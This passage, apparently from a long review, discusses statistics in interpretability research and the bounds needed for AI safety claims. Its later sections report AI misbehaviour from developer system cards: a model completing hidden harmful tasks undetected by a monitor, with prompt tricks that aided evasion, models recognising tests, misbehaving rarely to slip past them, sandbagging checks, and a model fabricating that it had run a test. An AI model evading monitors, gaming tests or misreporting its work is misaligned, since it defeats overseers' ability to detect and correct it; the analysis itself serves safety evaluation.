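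XOR has only four input combinations, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the ambiguity. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first search. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond four did not reduce it further.

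The counts overstate how many different mechanisms there are. Circuits can count separately even if they differ only by a redundant connection. In another example network, four of 56 formulas for XOR passed the algorithm-first search. Two of them amount to "at least one input is on, but not both" and "it is not the case that both or neither are on". These two use the same neurons and differ only in whether a value of 1 stands for a condition or its opposite. But there is a real ambiguity about location, because either of two neurons could serve as the "at least one" gate.

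Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they couldn't search its earlier layers. They add that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation is good enough to predict and control behaviour.

### What unstable circuits show

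In their paper on dead-salmon results, Méloux and colleagues argue that non-identifiability is the root cause of many unstable explanations. They also concede that identifiability is "just a conceptual analogy" because nobody has yet formalised interpretability as a statistical inference task. In the later variance study, Méloux and colleagues more cautiously describe instability as a possible symptom of non-identifiability and also mention finite sampling.

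Instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it. If the scoring method is fixed and the circuit is defined as the 200 edges with the largest true average effects, there is one right answer unless edges tie at the cut-off. Low Jaccard overlap between circuits found from different samples can then come entirely from sampling error. In the earlier example with six edges, only one selection was correct, even though many samples would give a different one.

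A result can also be stable across datasets but unidentified, meaning that the data fit another explanation equally well. In the two-head example, a researcher who prefers the simpler formula would choose the additive mechanism on every new dataset, even if the interacting one were true.

Collecting more prompts helps distinguish these cases. If sampling error is the cause, the overlap should keep rising towards 1 as the sample grows. An overlap that levels off well below 1 suggests another cause, such as interchangeable edges or random choices in the search. Disagreement between scoring methods is harder to interpret, because each method may be estimating a different quantity. The best evidence of non-identifiability is a set of different circuits that all pass the same tests on the same data, as in the toy networks.

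### What to report alongside an interval

Joint interventions let researchers measure what they would otherwise have to assume. They can calculate the four-point contrast on each prompt and report an interval for its average, as they would for any other score. But GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and far more groups of three or more, so researchers have to choose the combinations their claim depends on.

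Fitting a formula to single-head data is a poor substitute. When Kadu and colleagues used such a formula, a cubic, to predict T, the median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for assuming no interaction. The formula's nominal 95% limits covered every tested combination in only 12 of the 31 runs.

If joint runs are impractical, a sensitivity analysis can show how large an interaction would overturn the conclusion. The separate effects of the two Greater-Than MLPs add up to 0.891. Suppose a researcher claims from these effects alone that removing both MLPs would lower the logit difference by at least 0.7. The claim fails if the interaction is below −0.191. Another pair of early MLPs in the same circuit had an interaction of −0.391, so the separate effects could not establish the claim without a joint run, however precisely they were measured. The interaction for the first pair was +0.216,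 so the claim is true.

Some assumptions have no convenient number attached, and authors then have to state them. In *Position*, Lin and Liu list three behind circuit claims based on patching: the circuit contains every causal pathway, patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel one, and the output measure captures the behaviour of interest. They found no dedicated section on such assumptions in any paper they audited. They ask authors to do five things:

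1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that identifies the effect.
3. List the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusion changes if key assumptions fail.

How much causal evidence a paper needs depends on its claim. A paper can report the average effect of patching one head over a stated set of prompts without showing that the circuit is complete. It does need to show completeness if it claims that the model performs a task only through that circuit. A high faithfulness score can't establish this, because it measures what the circuit can do alone, not what the other heads could do without it. Removing groups of heads is a more relevant test. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the three name movers together,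 the effect of another head, L10H2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

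## How often papers report intervals and repeated runs

There appears to be no published count of how many interpretability papers report confidence intervals, significance tests or results from several seeds. Researchers have counted related things, such as how many papers state their causal assumptions.

### The nearest counts

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, come closest to measuring how often papers report intervals and repeated runs. They built an AI agent that reads a project's text, code and data, reruns the experiments and fills in a checklist. One item requires a project to give a measure of uncertainty or significance for its key results and explain what variation the measure captures. Six of ten published projects by human researchers passed this item, and none of 20 projects by an AI research agent did.

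Six out of ten is a very rough estimate. The 95% interval would run from 31% to 83% even if Bai and colleagues had drawn the ten projects at random, but they chose the projects themselves. The zero out of 20 applies to one research agent working from similar instructions, so it isn't evidence about papers by people.

Bai and colleagues also found that more than 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check. This isn't the share of findings that were irreproducible, because a project could fail if one block of code didn't run or repeated another block. Human experts agreed with the evaluating agent about repetition only 30–40% of the time. Some failures were more serious, such as a published project that lacked the code for its probe experiments and robustness tests.

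Another failure looks like sampling error. The research agent had found a circuit for completing acronyms and reported a logit correlation of 0.66, without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The evaluating agent used the full dataset and got 0.72. If the measure is an ordinary correlation across examples, a 95% interval from 20 examples would run from about 0.31 to 0.85, so reporting an interval would have shown that the two results are compatible. Bai and colleagues counted a failure because they allow a deviation of at most 5%, whatever the sample size. The research agent was still at fault for not disclosing that it used a subset.

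*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) used language models to code 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the strength of each claim with the type of evidence behind it. In 53.5% of the claims, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%, the wording was stronger than the method supports. For example, a paper might say that a layer "encodes" sentiment when its only evidence is a probe that predicts sentiment from the layer's activations.

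That interval comes from resampling whole papers. It doesn't account for the non-random choice of papers or for disagreements about how to code them. The rate falls to 47% if phrases like "the circuit" are treated as naming conventions rather than claims that the circuit is unique. A paper can word its claims cautiously or overclaim whether or not it reports intervals.

In *Position*, Lin and Liu looked for stated causal assumptions, first in ten papers that included well-known work on circuits and sparse autoencoders. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Even if 26% of all papers had such a section, a random sample of ten would include none of them 5% of the time.

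Two coders then judged 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract rarely shows which sections the main text contains, so this result adds little evidence. When the coders judged how far each paper disclosed its assumptions, they agreed on 57% of the papers (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu selected their first sample deliberately and warn against reading their figures as prevalence estimates. They did not record intervals, tests or seeds.

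*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) classifies 138 studies by how they built their dictionaries and what they used them for. It also records details such as the model and the comparison method, but the coding scheme it describes has no field for seeds or intervals, so the paper doesn't show how often studies report them.

### Older counts and a feasible new one

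*NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018) reviewed 121 supervised learning papers from the 2017 NeurIPS conference. It covers machine learning in general and predates most of the work on language-model circuits. Of the papers reviewed, 32% reported confidence intervals, but none of those explained how it had calculated them or gave a reference. Only 3% made a formal statistical comparison between methods.

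*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) gives a much lower figure for another conference of the same year. A text search of the 194 papers accepted at ICLR 2017 found "confidence interval" in 11 and terms such as "p-value" or "t-test" in 11 others, for a total of 11%. The gap may partly reflect differences between the conferences, but the papers were also counted differently. A text search misses a paper that prints "±" without naming it, and it counts a paper that mentions p-values without calculating any. Anyone doing a new count for interpretability would first have to decide how to treat such papers.

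The number of papers is no longer much of an obstacle to measuring how often they report intervals and repeated runs. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers by how far they treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its behaviour. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) assembled 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms for an automated research system. A random sample of 400 papers from a collection like that would estimate a reporting rate to within about five percentage points, apart from errors in classifying the papers. People would have to check a subset by hand to measure those errors.

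### What "yes" means on the NeurIPS checklist

Answers on conference checklists may be an unreliable measure of how often papers report error bars, because authors have a reason to prefer "yes". According to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), NeurIPS tried out a reproducibility checklist on its 2018 papers and made it compulsory for 2019 submissions. Authors could answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each item, including one on clearly defined error bars. For many items, papers with a "yes" had a higher acceptance rate, though better papers may be more likely both to earn a "yes" and to be accepted.

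On the 2024 version, which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces, authors state whether they report properly defined error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance. They should answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or tests, at least for the experiments behind their main claims. The guidance, which van der Ben and colleagues print in their 2026 paper, also tells authors to state:

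- which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the random initialisation or the split between training and test data;
- how they calculated the error bars, and under what assumptions;
- whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error.

It also warns against symmetric error bars that reach impossible values, such as negative error rates. A "yes" doesn't show that an author followed all of this guidance, though doing so would leave readers in little doubt.

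Four interpretability papers that answered "yes" did so on quite different grounds. Dalili and Mahdavi report the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. Trott reports standard errors and significance tests, and trained no models for the study. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports both bootstrap intervals and results across seeds, with the calculations in appendices. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) justifies its answer only by referring to three tables.

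The absence of error bars can also be hard to interpret. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), which describes a method that learns which edges to remove, reports none. The paper explains that users can set only an approximate target for circuit size, so repeated runs produce circuits of different sizes. It instead includes scatterplots of performance against size for many settings, which may show more about variation than an average over three seeds would. But differences in circuit size affect only comparisons between runs, so the paper could still have reported an interval over test prompts for each circuit.

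*PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of activation patching, also answers "no". It tests each method on a fixed set of 50 failures per model, and the model's responses are deterministic, so the paper describes the scores as exact. That is true for those 50 failures, but they are only a sample if the claim is about how well a method repairs failures of that kind. A method that repaired 30 of them would have a 95% interval of 46% to 72%, assuming independent cases.

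A paper that answers "no" may still use repeated runs. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026), which is not an interpretability paper, averages results over three seeds but answers "no" because it doesn't report their spread.

### Eight papers compared

Practice varies among papers that describe their repeats in detail. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines whether standard scores for autoencoders are repeatable, and *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares the effects of removing matched latents in dictionaries from different seeds. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) transfers interpretability tools from one model to another. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares the circuits that discovery methods find with reference circuits.

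The table adds four papers already discussed. All eight explain at least part of how they handled uncertainty, so they are probably more careful than average, and most are too recent to have had much influence. The table therefore can't show how common these practices are.

| Paper | Sample and repeats | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* | Many method settings, with varying circuit sizes | Scatterplots, no error bars |
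| *PatchBench* | 50 fixed failures per model and method | Single scores, no error bars |
| Dalili and Mahdavi | Three seeds | Mean and standard deviation |
| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | Three seeds in one comparison, one seed in another | Variance split by source in the first comparison |
| *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* | Autoencoders trained from five seeds | Middle 95% of resamples |
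| *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* | Five seeds that redraw prompts and controls, with fixed evaluation prompts | Two 95% intervals, one from resampling models and one from resampling pairs of models |
| *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* | 100 validation and 100 held-out prompts, three donor draws, 30 seeds | Donor draws averaged within each prompt first |
| He and colleagues | Many simulated tests, but each live test run once | Paired bootstrap with 2,000 resamples, and a false-discovery correction |

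"Five seeds" means five newly trained autoencoders in one of these papers and five new draws of prompts in another. Redrawing prompts takes much less compute than retraining and can still change a result. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, average recovery, the measure of how well a transferred tool works, ranged from 14% to 65% across the five seeds when the transfer relied on only ten exam questions. A single seed could have given either figure. The extra seeds also exposed a flaw in the original run, which had used the first prompts in the list instead of a random draw. Its small samples of film reviews were therefore all positive, which produced a dip or bump in the results that the other seeds didn't show.

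The unstable random controls for Pythia 1B in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* are a similar case. The first reported score was 36%, but eight extra draws averaged 8%.

Repeating the training with a different seed can change which method looks best. When *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* compared variants of one autoencoder design over three seeds, each seed produced a different winner on nine of the measures. On another 16, two seeds produced the same winner and the third produced a different one. The paper compared different designs using only one seed, because those autoencoders were trained on five times as much text and repeating the training would have taken too much compute. Using one seed is less risky there because the differences between designs were larger, but the paper still recommends repeating the comparison.

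He and colleagues show that correcting for multiple comparisons can change the results very little. They registered 224 claims, including one they never tested, and the e-BH procedure kept all 220 certified claims at a false discovery rate of 5.1%. The correction had so little effect because nearly every claim succeeded.

### Qualitative evidence and common guidelines

Researchers also disagree about how much of this reporting a young field should demand. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an Anthropic essay, Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability is where biology was when people first saw cells through a microscope. Nobody needed a significance test to believe in cells, because the pattern was too detailed to be noise or a fault in the lens. Olah and Jermyn call such evidence the "signal of structure". It can be convincing even when the examples are cherry-picked, since the cells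 would be real no matter how many dull samples the observer had ignored.

Their objection to routine statistics is mainly about validity. Some papers, they write, invent a metric, assume it tracks an interesting property and then measure it very carefully, with error bars, even though the assumption is the weak point. In their own work, summary statistics made a new way of training dictionaries look promising until they inspected the features. They also point out that a test compares only hypotheses someone has already thought of. A physicist in the 1800s, for example, could have tested many theories of why the Sun shines without considering nuclear fusion.

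Stable results are not necessarily valid. Under heavy noise, GPT-2 small's circuits were stable but performed poorly. This is a reason to check the metric as well as its precision. But a reported number has sampling error whether or not the metric is a good one, and calculating that error from saved per-prompt scores takes little work.

The signal of structure can support the claim that a pattern exists, but it can't settle whether one head matters more than another or whether a circuit explains 87% of a behaviour or 75%. A striking pattern also doesn't always reflect what the model learned, since random networks can yield plausible explanations too. Olah and Jermyn accept that the structure must not come from another source. They mention saliency maps that mostly reflect the input image, and warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. A comparison with random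 networks therefore fits their approach.

Others want common standards now. Méloux and colleagues want papers to routinely report how stable a circuit is, and suggest a Jaccard index of 0.8 as a guideline. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) calls for the field to develop guidelines that outsiders can use to audit a study. It describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached conflicting conclusions about how networks learn a family of mathematical operations. A third paper found that both were partly right but not comparable, because their methods differed. Narrower intervals would probably not have resolved that dispute, so it is a stronger argument for shared methods than for error bars.

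Lan and colleagues agree that a free-form start was good for the field, but think researchers have now learned enough to begin setting standards. They argue that even if a method only has to work in practice, someone still has to define "work" and measure it. They answer the objection that standards stifle new ideas by saying that guidelines should be minimal, open to revision and never a definitive test of quality. They propose an online platform, modelled partly on software forums, where researchers would post replications and negative results and debate each guideline. They concede that the platform depends on users they don't yet have. The guidelines in their main text include random baselines, held-out data and several prompt distributions, but not confidence intervals.

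Lin and Liu propose using the existing conference checklists to make authors disclose their causal assumptions, but they acknowledge that authors might respond with boilerplate. The answers to the error-bar question suggest that this is a real risk. It would be more useful to require authors to state in one sentence what they resampled or repeated and what they held fixed. *PatchBench* could have met this requirement by stating that the 50 failures were held fixed, so that readers knew which conclusions the scores could support.

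## Statistical standards for safety claims

An interpretability result can influence whether a developer releases a model or how closely people monitor it afterwards, so the statistical evidence it needs depends on what would happen if it were wrong. The usual 5% significance threshold limits false positives, but for many safety claims, missing a real effect is worse.

### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Costly error | Evidence needed |
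|---|---|---|
| This component drives the harmful behaviour | Developers fix the wrong part of the model | An interval for the effect that lies wholly above a minimum size |
| Removing it has no other effect | The removal damages something else | An equivalence bound for each behaviour that matters |
| The model lacks this property | The property appears after release | An upper bound on how often it occurs |
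| This monitor catches nearly all cases | Harmful cases get through | A lower bound on sensitivity, the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags |

The last three claims look better when the experiment is small, just as a circuit passes some of Shi and colleagues' tests more easily with less data. These claims therefore need bounds, which are wider for smaller experiments.

The second claim covers everything else the model does, which is more than anyone can test. So the developer has to name the behaviours that matter, decide how large a loss is tolerable for each, and use that loss as the margin in an equivalence test.

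A developer who names 20 behaviours doesn't need to correct for 20 tests, because the claim succeeds only if every test passes. But this requirement can make a true claim fail. Even when the removal is harmless, if the tests are independent and each has a 95% chance of passing, all 20 will pass only about 36% of the time.

### Bounds from tests without a failure

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, so the number of tests needed is

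n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

To bound the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a developer needs 299 tests without a failure. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. These are one-sided bounds, which Asiaee also uses for certification, because a safety claim only needs to rule out failure rates higher than the one claimed. A two-sided 95% interval would require 368 tests for the 1% bound.

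| Failures observed | Tests needed for a bound of 1% | Tests needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 628 | about 63,000 |

The developer has to choose a row before testing starts. If a developer plans 299 tests, sees one failure and extends the run to 473, a model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Testing several candidate models causes the same problem. If five versions all fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one gets through 299 tests without a failure is 22%.

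Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is low enough depends on how often the model is used. At a million uses a day, that rate would still allow 100 failures a day.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, contains a result of this kind. A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic looked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities. A grader model rated 500 randomly chosen transcripts from chemical and biological tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. The upper bounds are therefore about 0.6% and 1%, but they apply only to sandbagging that the grader would detect. If a grader detects only 80% of failures, a bound of 1% on the true rate requires 373 tests with no detected failures instead of 299.

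Independence matters here as much as it does for averages. In its automated behavioural audit, Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations per model from about 2,100 sets of instructions, most of them used twice. For a behaviour that never appeared, the bound on its rate would be 0.07% if all the investigations were independent, and 0.14% if two runs of the same instructions always gave the same result.

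The same arithmetic gives a lower bound on a monitor's sensitivity. If a monitor catches 59 out of 59 harmful cases, its sensitivity is above 95%, with 95% confidence, and catching 299 out of 299 raises the bound to 99%. Finding the cases is the hard part. If one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, collecting 299 naturally occurring examples requires searching about three million transcripts by some method other than the monitor.

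Developers construct harmful cases to measure a monitor's sensitivity, and the result depends on how they construct them. In Anthropic's LinuxArena test, Mythos 5.1 had an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one to complete on a real Linux machine, while another Claude model read its whole transcript. Anthropic searched for prompts that helped the model evade this monitor. With extended thinking turned off, Mythos 5.1 completed the harmful task undetected in about 22% of attempts.

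That figure is a share of all attempts, many of which failed for other reasons, so it isn't the share of harmful acts that the monitor missed. When a prompt limited the model to one short sentence per turn, it completed the harmful task in about half of its attempts. If both figures come from the same prompt, the monitor missed roughly 44% of the completed tasks. Anthropic's intervals come from resampling attempts, so they show how precisely Anthropic measured the rate on these tasks, not how the monitor would do on others.

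### When a bound stops applying

A bound on the failure rate holds for inputs like those in the test. Suppose a share f of deployment inputs are of a kind the test never included, and nothing is known about how the model handles them. The overall failure rate could then be as high as

(1 − f) · p + f

If 2% of inputs are unfamiliar and all of them could cause failures, a test bound of 1% on the failure rate rises to about 3% overall. With a test bound of 1 in 10,000, even 0.1% unfamiliar inputs raise the overall bound to 0.11%, eleven times the test bound. Beyond some point, running more of the same tests is therefore much less useful than finding out what they leave out.

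A model that recognises tests also weakens the bound. If it always behaves well on the tests it recognises, only the unrecognised tests provide information about deployment. If it recognises a share r of n tests, the effective sample size is n(1 − r).

Anthropic estimated r for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model with an April 2026 system card. It trained a second model to translate activations into short texts, then checked whether those texts mentioned an evaluation. After Anthropic removed scenarios that openly discussed testing, 7.6% of the model's turns in the behavioural audit showed awareness of being evaluated, and in most of these the model didn't say so. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 real coding sessions with about 2,700 turns, the method flagged seven turns, or 0.3%.

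If the 7.6% rate applied to every test, 299 tests would count as 276, and the bound would rise only from 1% to 1.1%. But Anthropic found particularly high rates in some scenarios that a safety claim depends on heavily, including ones where the model faced shutdown or had great autonomy in a high-stakes situation. If the model recognised 90% of these as tests, 299 of them would count as about 30, and the bound would be 9.5%. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's scores on these scenarios, which is mildly reassuring.

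Other Claude models show similar signs. The AI news site Transformer reported in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* that the model called out its evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use, though the effects on behaviour were modest.

A model could also evade a test without recognising it, by misbehaving very rarely. If it acted harmfully once in 100,000 uses, it would pass a test of 30,000 inputs 74% of the time and still act harmfully about 100 times in ten million uses. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1's ability to act rarely by telling it to take a harmless action 1% of the time. In three settings where the model had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 samples per setting. When the prompt supplied a random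 identifier, it took the action, but less than 1% of the time. Anthropic points out that acting less often than instructed makes the behaviour harder to catch with a test of fixed size.

### Detecting altered safety training

Measuring activations could help with rare behaviour, because the behaviour doesn't have to occur during the test. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes a scanner that checks whether someone has removed or weakened a model's training to refuse harmful requests. It works as follows:

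1. Run the model on 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home.
2. In each of the middle layers, subtract the average activation on the harmless prompts from the average on the harmful ones. This gives a direction.
3. Measure how far apart the two groups lie along that direction, in pooled standard deviations.
4. Keep the layer with the largest separation. A model passes above 3.5 and gets a critical rating below 2.0.

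Messenger scanned 14 models for three concepts (harmful content, attempts to hijack the model's instructions, and requests it should refuse), which gave 42 separations. Bootstrap intervals from resampling the 16 pairs had a median width of 3.36, nearly as large as the pass mark. Of the 42 intervals, 26 (62%) crossed the pass mark, so it was often unclear whether a model passed.

For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the estimated separation on harmful content was 8.37, which is above its own 95% interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger attributes this to selection bias, because the direction was chosen to best separate the same pairs used to measure the separation. That bias is real but probably isn't the whole explanation. It would have raised the interval too if each resample had chosen its own direction, and the interval would have centred near 8.37 if the direction had stayed fixed. Two base models,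 which had no safety training, also had estimates just below their intervals (0.69 against 0.76 to 2.70, and 0.48 against 0.52 to 1.63). The estimates and intervals may therefore come from slightly different calculations, perhaps on different layers.

Choosing the direction and layer on some pairs and measuring the separation on others would remove the bias. More pairs would narrow the intervals, and about 180 would reduce the median width to 1. That number is practical because the scan now takes only 10 to 40 seconds.

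Messenger recommends reporting the lower limit of the interval instead of the estimate. This suits a safety test because passing an altered model is the more serious error. Under this rule, all seven models that were altered or had no safety training would fall below the pass mark on harmful content, but so would five of the seven standard instruction-tuned models. One of those five complied with only 5% of harmful requests in a separate behavioural test.

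The rule also catches two of the altered models only because their intervals are wide. One is a version of Gemma 2 from which someone had tried to remove the refusal direction. It had an estimate of 4.54 and complied with 100% of harmful requests. The other is DarkIdol, a Llama model fine-tuned to stop refusing, which had an estimate of 5.45 and complied with 97%. With more prompts, the lower limits would probably rise above 3.5 and both models would pass. More prompts wouldn't help the scan identify the change in DarkIdol, because the model's activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts.

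A second check compares the model's directions with those of a trusted original. To pass, the model needs a cosine similarity above 0.8 and a change in separation below 20%. DarkIdol passes this check too. Messenger counts the altered Gemma model as caught, but the model should pass at the layer the scanner would select, where the similarity was 0.83 and the change about 15%. The model fails only at some other layers, where the similarity fell as low as 0.70.

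Across the 14 models, those with a larger separation tended to comply less (r = −0.546, p = 0.043). The 95% interval runs from about −0.83 to −0.02, and it may be too narrow because several of the models are versions of one another. Messenger classified each model using thresholds set on the other 13 and got 10 of 14 right, with an interval of roughly 45% to 88% for the accuracy. Messenger advises against using the scanner as the only safety check and recommends behavioural tests for any model that passes.

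### Interpretability evidence in system cards

Anthropic's system cards contain some of the most detailed published uses of interpretability in safety assessments. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company experimented with these methods, which it describes as practical tools for investigating behaviour. Later cards show how much the statistical support varies between results.

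| Evidence | Basis | Control | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing test awareness (Mythos Preview) | Automated audits of an early version | Directions from unrelated sentences | Transcripts |
| Emotion and personality directions affect destructive actions (Mythos Preview) | Internal coding sessions, cut off just before the action | Steering the opposite way | Scenarios |
| Amplifying an "unsafe and risky code" latent (Mythos Preview) | One coding session, continued many times | Steering the opposite way | Continuations of that session |
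| Unspoken reasoning about graders (Mythos Preview) | Two training transcripts | None | No interval |
| Internal states that differ from stated reasoning (Mythos 5.1) | Flagged transcripts, mostly from an early version | None | No interval |

The first experiment is the most careful. Anthropic calculated three directions related to test awareness and subtracted each from the model's activations during the behavioural audit. It also subtracted several control directions, calculated from sentence pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Suppressing test awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Subtracting the control directions had smaller or non-significant effects.

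The controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of this size would have had the same effect. But as in a permutation test, the number of controls limits the strength of the evidence, and at least 19 are needed to reach a p-value of 0.05. Sentences about trains are a weak control, too. A direction for test awareness may also represent general suspicion, and a less suspicious model would cooperate more with misuse even if it had never thought about tests. Directions for suspicion of a user that don't involve testing would be a better control.

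The next two rows differ in what the intervals cover. For the emotion and personality directions, Anthropic calculated intervals across scenarios, the right unit for a claim about destructive actions in general. Steering with directions for calm, positive emotions made such actions more likely. Anthropic tested many directions and reports the groups with reliable effects, without mentioning a correction for multiple comparisons or a second set of scenarios. But the same pattern appeared in sessions without steering, which makes a chance result less likely.

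The intervals for the "unsafe and risky code" latent come from repeated continuations of one session in which the model hunted for login credentials. They show that strongly amplifying the latent reliably made the model refuse in that session, but they don't measure the effect in other sessions. Anthropic reports that moderate amplification had the opposite effect in some settings.

The last two rows are case studies. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into text, and a Claude-based investigator looked for places where that text differed from what the model had said. It found ten patterns. In one example, the model claimed to have tested a game strategy, but the text from its activations indicated that it had never run the test. The session had no tool for running code, which confirms the fabrication, but the only evidence that the model represented it as a fabrication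 comes from the translation tool.

Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts as concerning, so these findings don't show how common the patterns are or how often troubling internal states accompany good behaviour. Running the same investigation on ordinary transcripts, and on transcripts paired with activations from a different conversation, would show how often it produces false positives. By contrast, Anthropic gives 95% intervals for the behavioural scores elsewhere in the card, based on about 4,100 investigations.

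Claims about awareness are particularly hard to establish. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded from interpretability analyses that the model was aware its reckless actions were transgressive. But a latent that responds to risky code would also be active when the model performs the same operation with permission, so the relevant comparison is between permitted and forbidden versions of the same action. In the credential search, Anthropic found clear evidence that Mythos Preview represented its actions as risky, but not that it knew they were wrong.

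Outsiders can't repeat any of these experiments, because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders can't repeat several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results either. The review found similar practices in system cards from OpenAI and Google. It also criticises Anthropic for reporting declines in safety quietly, under a reassuring headline. Declines would be harder to play down if developers published their pass marks before testing.

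### How strict the standards should be

The strictest approach, borrowed from medicine, would require researchers to register the claim in advance, confirm it on new data and have an independent team replicate it. Lan and colleagues argue that organisations in safety-critical fields can't use interpretability findings that nobody can certify. Earlier results support some of this caution. For example, the difference Huang found between copying and arithmetic shrank in the larger run planned in advance.

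Exploratory findings can be useful well before they meet such standards. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic flagged transcripts in which selected latents were more active than in 99% of a comparison set. With 50 independent latents, this rule would flag about 39% of ordinary transcripts, so a flag is poor evidence that anything is wrong. But after sorting and human review, the flagged transcripts led Anthropic to real problems, including a training task in which the model was told to delete files but had no tool for doing so. Confirming that the tool was missing didn't require a p-value, and waiting for a replication would have meant training on a faulty task for longer.

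That case was easy because people could check the lead directly. The argument for speed is weaker when the interpretability result is itself the evidence, as in a claim that a model has no hidden goals, or when the result is reassuring. A false alarm usually leads to some extra testing, but false reassurance can lead to the release of a dangerous model, so a warning needs much less evidence than a reassuring result.

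Confirming a claim on new prompts is often quick, as it was for He and colleagues' claims about refusals. Independent replication takes longer, particularly for closed models, where an outside team first needs access to the weights, so it makes sense to require it only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

### Requirements that rise with the stakes

Lan and colleagues point to a medical precedent for grading evidence called GRADE, which clinicians and methodologists created to rate the quality and certainty of medical studies. The scheme below synthesizes the evidence in this and earlier sections and is not an established standard.

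| Decision | Cost of a wrong result | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| What to investigate next | Some wasted work | Examples, how researchers found them, and how many cases they searched |
| Whether to change training or add a safeguard | A useless or harmful change | An effect interval over independent scenarios, matched controls, and confirmation on new prompts |
| Whether to rely on a monitor | Harmful cases that nobody reviews | A lower bound on sensitivity, including deliberate attempts at evasion, and the rate of false alarms |
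| Whether to release a model or drop another safeguard | Harm on a large scale | A claim and pass mark fixed in advance, tests of the final weights, an allowance for recognised tests, and replication by a separate team |

The case studies of Mythos 5.1 only partly meet the first requirement, because Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts it searched. The experiment on test awareness comes close to meeting the second. Messenger's scanner can help decide which models to examine first, but its results don't justify releasing a model. Most of the interpretability results in the table of system-card evidence come from early versions, and such findings would need to be repeated on the final weights before they could support a release.

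Some claims would take too many tests to verify directly. Showing that a harmful action happens less than once in a million uses would take about three million independent tests without a failure. A developer could instead combine two weaker bounds. If 30,000 tests without a failure bound the failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and a monitor that catches all 59 constructed failures has its miss rate bounded below 5%, then undetected failures occur in fewer than 5 in a million uses, with at least 90% confidence. Testing that directly at the same confidence would take about 460,000 tests. The combined bound holds only if the monitor catches the model's real failures as reliably as the constructed ones, and the LinuxArena results show that a monitor's sensitivity can fall far when a model is trying to avoid detection.
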